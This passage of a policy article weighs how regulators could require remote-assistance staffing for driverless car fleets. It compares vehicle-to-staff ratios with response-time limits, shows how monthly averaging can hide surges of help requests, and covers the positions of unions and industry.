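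The law would also have to define which vehicles count. In February, Waymo had 70 agents, or one for every 43 cars it owned but perhaps one for every 17 in service. With a limit of 20 cars per agent, the company would be well over if the law counted all its cars, but within the limit if it counted only those in service. The law would need to define staff too, since a company could otherwise meet the ratio by counting hotline workers or people who are not certified to suggest paths.

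A ratio is a much better measure for staff who watch vehicles continuously, because their work grows with each vehicle they watch. The drone rule and China's guideline both take this approach. When staff only answer requests, a time limit for responding comes closer to what passengers and other road users experience.

A limit on response times needs a separate rule for surges in requests, and averaging can obscure a serious failure. Suppose a company must start answering 95% of requests within ten seconds, measured over a month. If its fleet sends 3,000 requests an hour, it could answer about 108,000 late in 30 days and still comply. In the earlier example of a power cut, 70 supervisors answered 8,400 requests an hour. If every answer were late for five hours, the total would be 42,000, less than half the allowance, so the company would pass even in a month when its cars blocked a city. If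 the regulator measured every hour separately, the company would fail, but to comply it might have to employ more than twice as many people to cover a few hours a year.

A company could also meet the limit in harmful ways, by setting its cars to ask for help less often or by pressing its agents to answer before they understand the scene. California's 30-second rule for emergency calls largely avoids the first problem, since the company does not decide when a dispatcher calls. The city can also check compliance from its own telephone records. Only the company has records of its vehicles' requests, so a time limit for those would need audits or mandatory reporting.

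Companies have shown little interest in either kind of rule, and none told Markey how often its vehicles request remote help, which a regulator would need to know to set such a rule. Their industry body, AVSC, prefers voluntary guidance.

Transport unions in the United States oppose a bill on autonomous vehicles over safety concerns, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed two California bills that would have required a trained person aboard heavy driverless trucks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024. Such a law would set a ratio of one vehicle per person and protect jobs as well as road users. AV Market Strategist likewise attributes China's 1:3 figure partly to fears of job losses among taxi drivers. A ratio meant to protect jobs would not rise just because the vehicles needed less help.

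The danger comes from many cars needing help at once, which neither a fixed ratio nor a monthly average accounts for. The extra permit conditions that Koopman and Cummings want for large fleets would address this, as would the backup staff that Cummings wants. A regulator could reduce the cost of idle backup staff by letting a company choose between calling in more people and taking cars off the road before the queue gets too long, as Zoox told Markey it already does.
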